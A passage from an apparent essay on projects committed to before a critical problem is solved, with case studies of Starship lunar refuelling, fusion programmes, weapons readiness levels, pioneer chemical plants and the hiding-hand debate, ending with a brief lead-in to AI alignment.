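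Progress has been quicker since. Starship reached orbit for the first time in September 2026, on its fourteenth test flight (CBS News). On 14 November the next ship came back after about 22 hours in space, and two mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it. *SpaceX Catches a Starship* (Smith, 2026) calls this the first time a spacecraft returned from orbit and was caught at its launch site. The booster missed its catch and ended up in the Gulf of Mexico.

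The Flight 15 catch gave SpaceX a used heat shield to examine, but the company has not yet reflown an upper stage. Like the Shuttle, Starship uses ceramic tiles, but its steel body tolerates more heat than the Shuttle's aluminium one, and most of its tiles have the same shape. Wall (2026) reports in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* that SpaceX has reflown boosters on two occasions but has not shown a quick turnaround for either stage. Musk's target is 10,000 launches a year by 2030, and the Shuttle's record is a good reason not to believe that forecast until the flights happen.

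Starship's sixteenth flight is due on 16 December at the earliest, 33 days after the fifteenth, which would be the shortest gap so far (Lausson, 2026, *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*). At that pace, fifteen tanker flights would take sixteen months. SpaceX has several launch pads and will probably speed up, but it needs to fly about five times as often to match its plan of one flight a week. The propellant transfer between two ships was scheduled for 2026 but had not happened by mid-November.

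In February 2026, NASA changed Artemis III from the first landing to a 2027 test in Earth orbit, where the crew's Orion capsule will dock with one or both of the landers that NASA is paying for. The landing moved to Artemis IV, in 2028. NASA used Gemini in a similar way, to practise rendezvous near Earth. The new test removes one untried step from the first landing, but it does not try out the refuelling. Wall reports in *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* that NASA had not set a firm launch date for Artemis III by late October.

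The second lander, from Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin, is a fallback, and NASA will use whichever is ready. But Blue Origin also has to store and transfer very cold propellant in space, which GAO lists as a risk to its schedule. The company had a separate setback in May 2026, when its rocket exploded on the launch pad. NASA has asked both companies for simpler plans that might still allow a landing in 2028.

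Late refuelling would only delay Artemis, since no lander can leave for the Moon without propellant. Some of the other unsolved problems would not stop a launch. Starship's crew cabin is about 35 metres above the ground, and astronauts will have no way back up if the lift fails. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports that the uncrewed test landing can leave out the lift and the life-support system. The test also needs fewer tanker flights than a real mission, so a successful landing will not prove the full refuelling sequence. SpaceX must show that the ship can take off again from the Moon, but not that it can reach lunar orbit and dock. The first crew will rely on several of these systems and manoeuvres before anyone has tried them at the Moon, and the Inspector General found that NASA would have no means of rescuing them.

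## Fusion: repeated commitments ahead of the physics and the fuel supply

Fusion power is already decades late. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that researchers would learn to control fusion within twenty years. Governments and investors have since paid for a series of machines whose designers expected to solve the remaining physics in time. *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (nuclear-news, September 2026) reported that no fusion experiment had yet produced more electricity than its facility consumed.

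### How fusion works and what "gain" measures

Fission reactors split heavy nuclei, whereas fusion joins light ones. The easiest pair to join is deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen:

deuterium + tritium → helium-4 (3.5 MeV) + neutron (14.1 MeV).

An MeV is a unit of energy for single particles. The neutron carries 80% of the energy out of the fuel. In a power plant, a surrounding layer called a blanket would catch the neutron and heat up, and that heat would drive a turbine. The helium nucleus carries the rest of the energy and can stay in the fuel and keep it hot.

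Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which takes a temperature above 100 million °C. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons. It has to stay hot and dense long enough to release more energy than was used to heat it. Magnetic confinement holds a thin plasma inside magnetic fields for seconds or longer, usually in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. Inertial confinement crushes a tiny capsule of fuel so hard that much of it burns before it flies apart, in less than a billionth of a second.

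Gain is the fusion energy that comes out divided by the energy that goes in, and it depends heavily on where people measure the input. For laser fusion, target gain counts only the light that reaches the target. Let G be the target gain, a the fraction of its electricity that the laser turns into light, and b the fraction of the fusion heat that turbines turn into electricity. A plant makes just enough electricity to run its own laser when

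G × a × b = 1.

A plant with a 10% efficient laser and 40% efficient turbines would need a target gain of 25 just to power the laser, with no electricity left to sell. At a gain of 100, it could sell three-quarters of its output. *Driver at 10 MJ and 1 shot/30min for inertial confinement fusion* (2024) puts the gain required for a power plant at 30 to 100.

### ZETA's false success

ZETA, the largest fusion machine of its day, started up at Harwell in England in August 1957. It sent a strong electric current through deuterium gas in a ring-shaped tube. The current's magnetic field squeezed the resulting plasma away from the walls, but a plasma held this way is unstable. If it bends slightly, the field becomes stronger on the inside of the bend than on the outside and pushes the bend further out until the plasma hits the wall. ZETA's designers added a second field along the tube to stiffen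 the plasma.

The team soon detected neutrons and estimated a temperature of 1 to 5 million degrees, hot enough for a small amount of fusion. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, Harwell's director, told reporters he was 90% certain that the neutrons came from fusion in the hot gas. His colleagues then measured the neutrons' energies in different directions. Random collisions in a hot gas would produce neutrons with the same energies in every direction, but neutrons travelling along the current had more energy than those travelling against it. Electric fields in the unstable plasma were accelerating a few nuclei into slower ones. These collisions produced some fusion but could never have led to a power plant, because most of the gas was too cool. Harwell withdrew the claim in May.

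Earlier machines had produced misleading neutrons in the same way, so the team should have checked for this before the announcement. But the error lasted only four months and did little harm beyond embarrassment. Britain had planned a larger successor but cancelled it in 1960, after rising costs prompted a closer look at the theory, which showed that the machine was unlikely to succeed.

Physicists also learned to measure a plasma's temperature directly instead of inferring it from neutrons. In 1969 a British team that included Derek Robinson, who had studied turbulence in ZETA, took a laser instrument to Moscow and confirmed that a Soviet tokamak was as hot as its builders had reported. Tokamaks use a much stronger magnetic field along the ring than ZETA did, which suppresses the worst bending of the plasma. Since then, most of the money for magnetic fusion has gone to tokamaks.

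### The National Ignition Facility's missed deadline

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and its weapons laboratories wanted another way to study thermonuclear explosions. Construction of the National Ignition Facility (NIF) began in Livermore, California, in 1997. Its 192 laser beams enter a gold cylinder about a centimetre long and heat the walls, which give off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a fuel capsule inside, and the recoil drives the rest inwards. The aim was ignition, in which helium nuclei from the first reactions heat the fuel faster than it cools, so the burn spreads.

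Livermore's simulations predicted that a laser energy of about 1.8 megajoules (MJ) would be enough for ignition. The laboratory had tested its models on an earlier laser with about a fortieth of that energy and had data from secret underground nuclear tests. The government committed to NIF knowing that some outside experts, notably Stephen Bodner of the Naval Research Laboratory, had warned that instabilities would prevent ignition. The building was finished in 2009, about seven years late, and cost $3.5 billion, roughly three times the first estimate.

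Livermore's deadline for ignition was the end of September 2012. By then its best shots had produced a few thousand joules of fusion energy, less than 0.2% of the laser energy.

The models had missed several effects. Plasma inside the cylinder scattered some of the laser light, which made the X-rays weaker and less even. The capsule's radius shrinks about thirtyfold, so if one side travels 1% further than the other, the difference is almost 30% of the final radius. Small bumps also grew as the capsule imploded, some of them starting where a thin film held it in place or where a tube let in the fuel. Material from the shell then mixed into the fuel and radiated the fuel's heat away. Ten years later, McCall (2022) wrote in *Cloud and Microjet Mix* that nobody had yet accounted for the low yields in detail, and proposed that jets of material from the inside of the shell caused them.

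After 2012 the scientists reshaped the laser pulse, which compressed the fuel less but made the implosion more stable. They also replaced plastic capsules with diamond ones, put less gas in the cylinder and used thinner filling tubes. Yields rose to about 0.05 MJ in 2018. A shot in August 2021 yielded 1.3 MJ. Nuclear News' *National Ignition Facility experiment achieves record-breaking yield* (2021) describes this as 25 times the 2018 record and eight times the yield of experiments that spring. Attempts to repeat the shot produced much less energy. For the shot of 5 December 2022, the scientists used a thicker capsule and about 8% more laser energy. The target received 2.05 MJ and released 3.15 MJ, making this the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than its target received.

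The yield jumped because ignition is a threshold. Once the fuel begins to heat itself, a slightly better implosion produces far more energy, but improvements below the threshold seem to achieve little. This makes both success and failure hard to predict. Livermore was too confident before 2012, and *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (2024) reports that the Department of Energy later concluded NIF could not reach gain as built.

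### NIF's record and its electricity bill

NIF's highest yield is 8.6 MJ, from a shot on 7 April 2025. The laser energy was 2.08 MJ and the target gain was 4.13 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). An earlier shot with the same design yielded 5 MJ, and the laboratory credits the difference to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser light. In February 2026, NIF's director reported that debris was damaging the optics and that his team had temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 MJ (Brunton, 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*). An upgrade to 2.6 MJ should begin operating in 2032 if it is funded, and the laboratory expects it to allow yields above 30 MJ.

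Each NIF shot draws roughly 300 MJ of electricity, and even the record shot released less than 3% of that amount as heat. Turbines could have turned that heat into about one kilowatt-hour of electricity. *Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion* (2025), a paper on the company Pacific Fusion's plans, puts NIF's facility gain at 0.016 for an ignition shot, compared with a target above 1.

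This comparison is a little unfair because NIF's designers never tried to make the laser efficient. The laser turns less than 1% of its electricity into light that reaches the target, so by the formula above it would need a target gain of more than 350 to power itself. Newer lasers could be more than ten times as efficient. But a power plant would also need cheap targets, durable optics, and a laser that fires about ten times a second, while NIF's fires a few times a day at most.

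NIF achieved ignition, its critical subproblem, ten years after the deadline. It lasted that long partly because the weapons laboratories could use its experiments whether or not the fuel ignited. They now use the ignition shots too, and in October 2025 they exposed samples of weapons-grade plutonium to the neutrons from one.

### Breeding enough tritium

Deuterium is plentiful in seawater, but tritium, the other fuel, hardly exists in nature and has a half-life of 12.3 years. A plant producing one gigawatt of fusion power, which might generate 400 megawatts of electricity, would use up about 56 kg of tritium running continuously for a year. The world's civil stock is only about 25 to 30 kg, nearly all of it a by-product of one type of fission reactor.

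Fusion plants would therefore have to make their own tritium. When a neutron hits a lithium-6 nucleus in the blanket, the nucleus splits into tritium and helium. The tritium breeding ratio is the number of tritium atoms a plant makes for each one it burns. Every reaction uses one tritium atom and releases one neutron, so a plant that lost any neutrons would need a way to multiply the rest to replace all the tritium it burned. Designers add beryllium or lead, whose nuclei can release two neutrons when a fast one hits them. If 15% of the neutrons miss the blanket because of openings for pipes and instruments, the rest must make an average of 1.24 tritium atoms each for the plant to reach a ratio of 1.05.

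The table shows what happens if the plant burns 56 kg a year and keeps a stock of 5 kg, of which about 0.3 kg decays annually.

| Breeding ratio | Tritium bred per year | Yearly gain or loss after decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50.4 kg | −5.9 kg |
| 1.00 | 56.0 kg | −0.3 kg |
| 1.05 | 58.8 kg | +2.5 kg |
| 1.10 | 61.6 kg | +5.3 kg |

A single plant with a tritium breeding ratio of 0.90 would exhaust the world's civil tritium stock in less than five years. A plant with a ratio of 1.05 could build up enough surplus tritium in two years to start a second plant.

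These figures leave out losses in handling the fuel, which could be large. If only 1% of the tritium burns on each pass through the plasma, a plant that burns about 150 grams a day has to recover and recirculate about 15 kg a day. Losing 0.1% of that would mean losing about 15 grams a day, or a tenth of what the plant burns. That would cancel the whole surplus at a breeding ratio of 1.10, and most blanket designs have calculated ratios between about 1.05 and 1.15.

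Governments have made tritium from lithium in fission reactors for decades, so the basic reaction is well established. Researchers have also bombarded small blanket samples with fusion neutrons. Some samples produced several per cent less tritium than calculated, a shortfall as large as the margin in many designs. No fusion machine has bred the fuel it burned, and nobody has run a complete blanket with the equipment to extract the tritium.

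Developers can postpone this problem because a first machine can run on bought tritium. It blocks them only when they want to build many plants. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge, says the industry has yet to address breeding seriously and hopes the national laboratories will do it, according to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*.

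### ITER's long delay

ITER, a tokamak under construction in southern France, is the largest magnetic fusion project. Its members, which include the European Union, the United States, China and Russia, signed the agreement in 2006 and expected a first plasma in 2016. They aim to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10, though ITER will not generate electricity. The best gain in any tokamak so far is about 0.67, which the Joint European Torus in England reached in 1997.

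Under the schedule ITER's managers announced in 2024, research will begin in 2034 and deuterium-tritium operation in 2039. Much of the latest delay came from manufacturing faults, such as misshapen joints between sections of the vacuum vessel and cracks in cooling pipes. *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that Europe's auditors warned in October 2025 that the cost of Europe's share had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion.

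Assembly has recently gone better. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that workers had installed the sixth of the vessel's nine modules almost six months early. They lowered the seventh into place on 25–26 November, and the last two are due by mid-2027 (Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026)).

The early commitment also tied ITER to older magnets. At a fixed ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field. ITER's field will be 5.3 tesla at the centre of the plasma. Newer superconductors should allow about 12 tesla in SPARC, a much smaller tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts. By this rule, SPARC could produce about 28 times as much power per cubic metre as ITER. ITER's planners could hardly have waited for magnets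 that did not yet exist, but the example shows that waiting can sometimes lead to a better design.

### Companies that sold electricity first

Private companies have promised to move much faster. They raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to nuclear-news, and two of the best-funded have agreed to sell electricity from plants they have not yet built.

Commonwealth tested a full-size magnet in 2021, before raising most of its money. It plans to run SPARC before finishing ARC, a power plant in Virginia due in the early 2030s. In 2025 Google agreed to buy half of ARC's planned 400 megawatts, and the Italian energy company Eni signed a contract worth more than $1 billion. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced another $1 billion of investment in July, bringing its total to $4 billion.

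*Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* (Gibney, 2026) reports that Commonwealth says its published papers "confirm" that ARC will produce more electricity than it uses. Some researchers replied that only an operating reactor can validate the predictions. *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), on the company's blog, argues that SPARC will be the next machine after NIF to get more energy from its fuel than goes in. That is plausible, because tokamaks are the best-understood fusion machines and SPARC's designers calculated a gain of about 11, so the gain could fall far short of that and still exceed 1. But SPARC has no breeding blanket, and it will not show how long ARC's materials can survive the neutrons.

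Helion, in Washington State, is taking a riskier approach. Its machine fires two rings of plasma into each other, compresses them with magnets and lets them expand. The expanding plasma pushes back on the magnetic field and drives a current in the surrounding coils, so the machine needs no steam turbine. Helion says this could recover more than 95% of the electricity used in each pulse. At 95%, fusion would have to replace only 2.5 MJ of a 50 MJ pulse before the machine made a surplus. At 85%, it would have to replace 7.5 MJ, three times as much. Carter considers direct recovery the company's clearest technical advantage if it works.

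In 2023 Helion agreed to open a plant by 2028 and to supply Microsoft with 50 megawatts the following year, with penalties if it failed. Its earlier forecasts had been poor. David Kirtley, its chief executive, said in 2014 that a reactor could be running in three years (Nuclear Engineering International's *Helion advances fusion energy program*). When construction of the plant began in July 2025, the company still expected its Polaris prototype to produce electricity that year (S&P Global's *Helion Energy breaks ground on fusion power plant* (2025)).

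In February 2026, Helion announced that Polaris had run on deuterium and tritium and reached 150 million °C, but the company has published no results showing net electricity. Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity* says that "net electricity" was an unclear description of the prototype's goal, and that Polaris only has to turn some fusion energy into electricity, which is much easier. Neuhauser's *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (2026) reported in September that the company was hedging on its dates. By November, Helion was aiming for full power by the end of 2030 (Heatmap News, *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants*, 2026).

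John Slough, a Helion co-founder who has since split with the company, told Scientific American that firing the plasmas together so fast makes them unstable, and that they lose their magnetic field before enough fusion can happen. Kirtley replied that Slough's models are out of date and that the pulse ends before many instabilities can grow.

Another dispute is about fuel. Helion eventually wants to fuse deuterium with helium-3, which releases most of the energy as charged particles that can push on the magnetic field. The reaction needs a temperature of about 200 million °C, and the company would have to breed the helium-3. Helion's case depends partly on saving energy by keeping the nuclei much hotter than the electrons. Karl Lackner and colleagues at a German plasma institute argue that collisions even out the temperatures and make the requirements much harder to meet. Helion answers that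 the temperature difference only has to last for one short pulse.

Both replies depend on timing, which measurements from Polaris could settle, but Helion publishes so little of this data that outsiders cannot tell who is right. Given Helion's record, the sceptics have the better case for now. Investors seem less worried. A week after Neuhauser's report, Helion's latest funding round grew to $500 million (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*).

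### Why the missed dates did little harm

A fusion machine that falls short of its goal produces too little energy, which endangers nobody. A working reactor would also be unlikely to cause a disaster, because the plasma contains only enough fuel for a short time and most disturbances cool it and stop the reaction. American regulators treat fusion plants more like particle accelerators than fission reactors (Paleja, 2026, *US company gets approval to build the world's first fusion power plant*). The plants would still contain radioactive tritium and metal made radioactive by neutrons, but the hazard is much smaller than that of a fission core. In the break-even formula, the further harm from failure is close to zero, so even a small chance of cheap, clean power can justify a large research budget.

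It also helped that nobody came to depend on fusion. Utilities kept building other power stations, and Microsoft can buy its 50 megawatts elsewhere. The blocking problems were also easy to notice once people measured the right thing. ZETA's team misinterpreted its neutrons for a few months, but people would soon have noticed if a fusion plant was failing to supply a city, whatever other measurements showed.

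Lack of money probably delayed some fusion machines, but it does not explain every missed date. Supporters of fusion sometimes say the old dates were reasonable and governments failed to pay for them. In 1976 American planners set out several possible schedules with a budget for each, and spending later fell below the budget for even the slowest. But NIF was funded and still reached ignition a decade late because its models were wrong, and with extra funding in 1958 Britain would have built a larger version of a machine that did not work.

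The harm beyond the money spent is difficult to estimate. Devoting some of the funding and scientists' time to other energy research might have done more good. A government that delayed cutting carbon emissions because it expected fusion would be taking a much greater risk, since emissions would keep accumulating while it waited.

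## How often such bets pay off: evidence from large sets of projects

Apollo, the atomic bomb and fusion power are famous, so they are a poor guide to how often projects succeed when they begin before a critical problem is solved. A better guide is the base rate of success, which is the share of all comparable projects that succeed, including forgotten ones.

Suppose 100 projects start with a critical subproblem unsolved, and 30 of them succeed. If historians write about half of the successes and a tenth of the failures, readers will find 15 successes and 7 failures and conclude that such projects succeed 68% of the time, more than twice the true rate.

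Quiet cancellations are the easiest failures to miss, because a company that drops a process after a bad year in the laboratory has little reason to publish what happened. Disasters can be missed too, because an accident that ends a project also scatters its staff, and its sponsors may prefer to keep quiet. The Soviet government did not publicly admit to its failed Moon rocket, the N-1, until the late 1980s. Collections of cautionary tales have the opposite bias, overrepresenting failures. We can't correct for either bias without knowing how someone chose the cases.

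Researchers can avoid most of this by choosing a class of projects before they look at the results, then following every project in it. The studies below do this only partly. They give fairly good evidence on whether weapons, chemical plants and public works ran late or over budget, and much weaker evidence on whether anyone solved the hard problem.

### How ready is a technology?

To compare many projects, researchers need to measure how much of each problem is still unsolved. They usually use NASA's scale of nine technology readiness levels. Level 1 is a paper study of a basic idea. GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999) illustrates the higher levels with a new aircraft radio.

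| Level | What engineers have done |
|---|---|
| 3 | Analysed the idea and tested a few elements, such as a circuit |
| 5 | Wired together hand-built versions of all the basic parts and tested them |
| 6 | Built a generic model and demonstrated it in a laboratory |
| 7 | Put the parts in a nearly final case and demonstrated them on a substitute aircraft |
| 8 | Installed the final radio in the intended aircraft and tested it with the other equipment |
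| 9 | Used it successfully on several test missions |

The Air Force's research laboratory considered level 6 an acceptable risk for launching a weapon programme and level 7 for starting detailed engineering. Most of the leading companies that GAO visited wanted level 8 before they committed to a product. Committing to a project with an essential technology at level 3 is nearly always a deferred-solution bet.

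The scale measures what engineers have demonstrated, not how hard the remaining work will be. One technology at level 4 may need only money and time, while another may be impossible. The scale also depends on engineers knowing what the technology will have to do. The Manhattan Project's plutonium gun passed its firing tests before anyone knew that reactor-made plutonium would not work in it.

### Were the projects late or over budget?

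GAO's 1999 study covered 23 technologies, four from companies known for fast product development and 19 from five weapon programmes. GAO asked the managers of each technology what readiness level it had reached when it was included in a product. Programmes whose key technologies started at level 6 or above were meeting their targets for cost, schedule and performance, while those that accepted technologies at level 5 or below had large overruns. Four of the products had been in development long enough for a full comparison.

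| Product | Readiness levels at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT anti-tank weapon | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | 8 | None | None |

This striking pattern comes from a weak sample. GAO chose some weapon programmes with problems and some without, and it picked the companies for their success. The managers rated their own technologies in hindsight, when many already knew the outcome. Both troubled products in the table are military and both trouble-free ones are commercial, so the difference could reflect how armies and companies buy things. GAO also acknowledged that changes in Comanche's scope and funding had contributed to its overruns.

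Comparing technologies within Comanche avoids some of these problems, because they all had the same customer and the same unstable budget. The engine and rotor, which started at level 5, added little to the overruns. The infrared sensor and the integrated electronics started at level 3, and about ten years later neither had got past level 5.

The delays in the table do not include time spent waiting before product development began. Ford's voice controls were in development for more than ten years before they went into the Jaguar, and Hughes held back its satellite for over ten years until better solar cells were ready. If a weapon programme plans to take eight years and runs 62% late, as BAT did, it finishes after 13 years. A programme that spends ten years on the technology and then five on the product finishes on schedule, but after 15 years. So the study is good evidence that waiting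 makes forecasts more accurate, but it does not show that waiting delivers the product sooner.

GAO's *Assessments of Selected Major Weapon Programs* (2006) found a similar pattern in a larger set of 52 programmes worth over $850 billion. Development costs had grown by an average of 34.9% on programmes that began with immature technology, compared with 4.8% on those that began with mature technology. Many of the programmes were unfinished, so both figures could still rise. The programmes that began with immature technology were probably also more ambitious in other ways, which would have raised their costs even if the technology had been ready.

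Even if immaturity caused the whole difference, a government that budgeted for the extra third in development costs might reasonably start early to get an important weapon sooner. The main danger is that officials approve a programme based on the lower cost figure.

The Congressional Budget Office's 1988 study of weapons that went into production while still in development found only a weak link between this overlap and overruns. The study measured something different from GAO's work, so its finding need not contradict GAO's results. Overlap shows only that production began before development ended. A factory can start early on a familiar design without much risk, but an early start should cause more trouble when the design depends on something nobody can do yet. The study is therefore a reason not to treat every early start as a deferred-solution bet.

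### Why programmes keep starting early

In 1999 GAO recommended that the Pentagon require key technologies to reach a high readiness level before it committed to developing and producing a weapon. The Pentagon generally agreed. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examined a newer fast-track route meant to take no more than five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technology. GAO recommended that such programmes start with mature technology or develop any immature technology separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

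It is too early to say how these 18 bets will end, but the early results are poor. Of eight programmes remaining on the fast track, seven still had immature technologies. Nine programmes that had entered since 2018 with several immature technologies had made only limited progress on them.

The 1999 study suggests why the advice had so little effect. The Pentagon's science budgets usually covered work only up to about level 5, so researchers who wanted to go further had to attach their technology to a weapon programme. Programmes competed for money by promising unusual performance, which encouraged them to accept unproven ideas. A manager who asked for another year to finish the technology could lose funding for the next phase, and then the whole programme. Managers therefore often had good reason to start before the technology was ready, whatever the chance of a solution, so we shouldn't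 assume that people who make these bets think the odds are good.

Some projects could do without a new technology, so it was not a critical subproblem for them. The Navy put an existing weapon-ejection system into its Virginia-class submarine when a new one did not mature as expected. The Jaguar team turned down a night-vision system as too expensive, although it had reached technology readiness level 8.

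### Did anyone solve the problem?

A project can run years late and still work. The best evidence on whether new technology eventually works comes from *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a RAND study for the US Department of Energy. It covered 44 plants that 34 companies had built in the United States and Canada to process chemicals, oil and minerals. Most used some new technology, and a few were standard plants included for comparison.

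More than half of the plants missed their production goals in the second six months after start-up. Most of the variation in output depended on how much of the technology was new and whether the plant handled solid materials. Cost estimates also fell further short when a plant used more new technology, was more complex, or had less of its site and design settled. Estimators had correctly anticipated most of the new safety and environmental rules, which Merrow and colleagues had expected to be a major cause of low estimates.

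These warning signs were visible long before the companies spent most of their money, but engineers often missed the design faults themselves, which then usually appeared only when the finished plant started up. A full design could account for 10% or more of a plant's capital cost, so companies normally decided to build a plant when they decided to design it. They were therefore committed before startup, the most informative test, as Langley was with his aircraft.

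The sample probably makes new technology look better than it was. It includes only plants that were built, so it omits processes that failed in the laboratory and plants that companies cancelled partway through. Companies also chose which plants to submit. RAND asked them not to choose any plant solely because its results had differed from expectations, but could not check what they left out.

An earlier phase of the same research, covering ten projects for new kinds of energy plant, gives some idea of what is missing. Cost estimates rose sharply for all ten. Only four had been built, and three of those performed poorly. Only one of the ten was therefore working well, though some of the six unbuilt plants may still have been in planning.

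Missing a production goal is also a mild failure. A plant running at 70% of capacity can still earn revenue while engineers improve it, and Merrow and colleagues point out that a disappointing first plant may pay off if later ones work well. The study did not follow the plants long enough to show how many problems remained unsolved.

Government programmes that aim at a commercial product have a worse record. In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll studied six: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the Space Shuttle, a breeder reactor, synthetic fuel from coal, and solar cells. They judged that only the satellite programme had met its goals and been worth the money. The solar cell programme had made real progress before its budget fell, and the other four were almost complete failures.

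One success in six is discouraging, but six hand-picked programmes cannot establish a success rate. Cohen and Noll were also judging whether each programme made economic sense, so the Shuttle counts as a failure even though NASA solved the problems that had kept it from flying.

A programme can also be cancelled after solving its technical problem. One of the weapons in GAO's 1999 study was a laser in a converted Boeing 747, meant to shoot down missiles. It destroyed one in a test in 2010, but the Pentagon ended the programme soon afterwards, partly because the aircraft would have had to fly too close to its targets. GAO had praised the Marines' amphibious vehicle for getting its technology ready first, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 2011 after years of rising costs and poor reliability. Readiness levels may predict overruns better than they predict whether a project is worth finishing.

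### Can ignorance of the difficulties help?

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that planners' ignorance was often useful. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), he argued that people underestimate how hard a project will be and also underestimate their own ability to solve problems. The first mistake leads them to start, and the second means they cope better than they expected. He called this the hiding hand. He wrote that people stuck with unexpected difficulties attack them "and sometimes even succeed" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *The Iron Law of Megaprojects vs. the Hiding Hand Principle*, 2019).

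One of Hirschman's examples was a paper mill at Karnaphuli, in what is now Bangladesh. It was meant to make pulp from bamboo, but 85% of the bamboo died. The managers found other raw materials. Hirschman thought the mill would never have won approval if its planners had foreseen the trouble.

If Hirschman was right, projects that begin before a critical problem is solved would succeed more often than a cautious forecast suggests. But he based the idea on only 11 projects, and some of his successes did not last. Flyvbjerg notes in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018) that even one of Hirschman's defenders later called one of them, the paper mill, "a disastrous development failure".

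Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, had already tested the idea on 2,062 infrastructure projects built between 1927 and 2013. He reasoned that if the hiding hand were typical, benefits would usually exceed their forecasts by more than costs did. This happened in about a fifth of the projects. In *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (Flyvbjerg, 2016), he concluded that ignorance leads people to start projects they should not. He and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call the more common pattern the malevolent hiding hand, in which planners underestimate the costs and overestimate the benefits.

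Several scholars objected. Lepenies (2018), in *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, blamed the statistical method for the result and defended the principle. Others thought Flyvbjerg had counted benefits too narrowly, since a road or dam may change a region in ways its planners never listed. Flyvbjerg replied that, according to research on transport projects, these wider effects make up only 10–20% of benefits where they exist, which is rarely enough to make a bad project worthwhile.

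In the most detailed reply, *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, Ika (2018) argued that a proper test must cover a project's whole life and its unintended effects. This is a good point, because Flyvbjerg had measured benefits in the first year of operation, and a dam can run for decades. Ika tested 161 World Bank-funded projects and found the hiding hand about four times as often as its opposite.

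But Ika's data came from supervisors, who each recalled a project they knew and scored it from 1 to 7, and people tend to remember their own work favorably. Ika also counted scores of 4 to 7 as success, so random scoring would produce a success 57% of the time. Although the hiding hand was more common than its opposite, it appeared in only 13% of the projects, a smaller share than Flyvbjerg had found.

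*A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) compared the full lifetime costs and benefits of 43 dams. It classified 14 of them (33%) as cases of the hiding hand and 9 (21%) as cases of its opposite. The 14 gained a total of $11.3 billion, while the 9 lost $2.3 billion. Another 18 kept roughly to budget and were worth building, so about three-quarters of the dams succeeded.

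The 33% figure is a generous estimate of how often Hirschman was right, because Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins counted any dam that ran well over budget and was still worth more than it cost, even if its benefits were no greater than planners had forecast. By their figures, only seven of the 43 dams (16%) both ran significantly over budget and exceeded their forecast benefits by an even larger proportion, which is close to the share Flyvbjerg found. Some of those extra benefits may also have come from higher fuel prices rather than ingenuity, because the study valued each dam by the fossil-fuel generation it replaced.

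The three datasets therefore agree more than the argument about which hand is more common suggests. On a strict definition, all three suggest that unexpected difficulties lead to unexpectedly large benefits in roughly 10–20% of projects. That rate is high enough to produce many good stories but too low to rely on when planning a project.

The true figure for projects that begin before a critical problem is solved could be higher or lower, because dams and roads mostly use familiar technology. Hirschman's mechanism also depends on people being unable to continue without solving the problem. The managers of the paper mill had to find new raw materials or stop making paper. When a problem doesn't stop the work, people can carry on without solving it, and may use their ingenuity to live with it.

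### Was anyone harmed?

No dataset measures how often projects that leave a safety problem unsolved go on to harm people. The studies above record money, dates and output. Chixoy in Guatemala, one of the 43 dams, appears with a 32% cost overrun and a net loss of $57 million. In the early 1980s, Guatemalan soldiers and militiamen killed hundreds of people from Río Negro, a village that had resisted making way for the dam's reservoir. The figures for Chixoy do not reflect these deaths, though the killings did not result from an unsolved engineering problem.

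We cannot use overruns to measure harm, because a project that postpones solving a safety problem may open sooner and cost less to build. A reactor that started up on time with nowhere to send its used fuel would count as a success by every measure in this section.

Accident records for aircraft, reactors and chemical plants generally cover only the problems that led to accidents. To calculate how often unsolved safety problems led to harm, researchers would also need a list of all those that existed when each project committed, including the ones that never hurt anyone. Such a list would be hard to compile even with full access to the files. For example, the organisations running the Apollo 1 rehearsal had not classed it as hazardous, although engineers knew that pure oxygen was dangerous. Some harms also take decades to appear, so researchers may later have to reclassify a project that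 looks safe today.

The dataset would also have to be large. The most dangerous project in the break-even table was worth starting only if the risk of failure was below about 1%. Showing that the risk was that low would take around 300 comparable projects without a catastrophe, by the same arithmetic as for the F-1's test runs.

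## Alignment plans that depend on later solutions

Nobody has 300 comparable projects for AI alignment, and the work is still under way, so we can judge it only by the developers' plans and early results. Its critical subproblem is how to tell whether an AI system is aligned when it is more capable than the people checking it.

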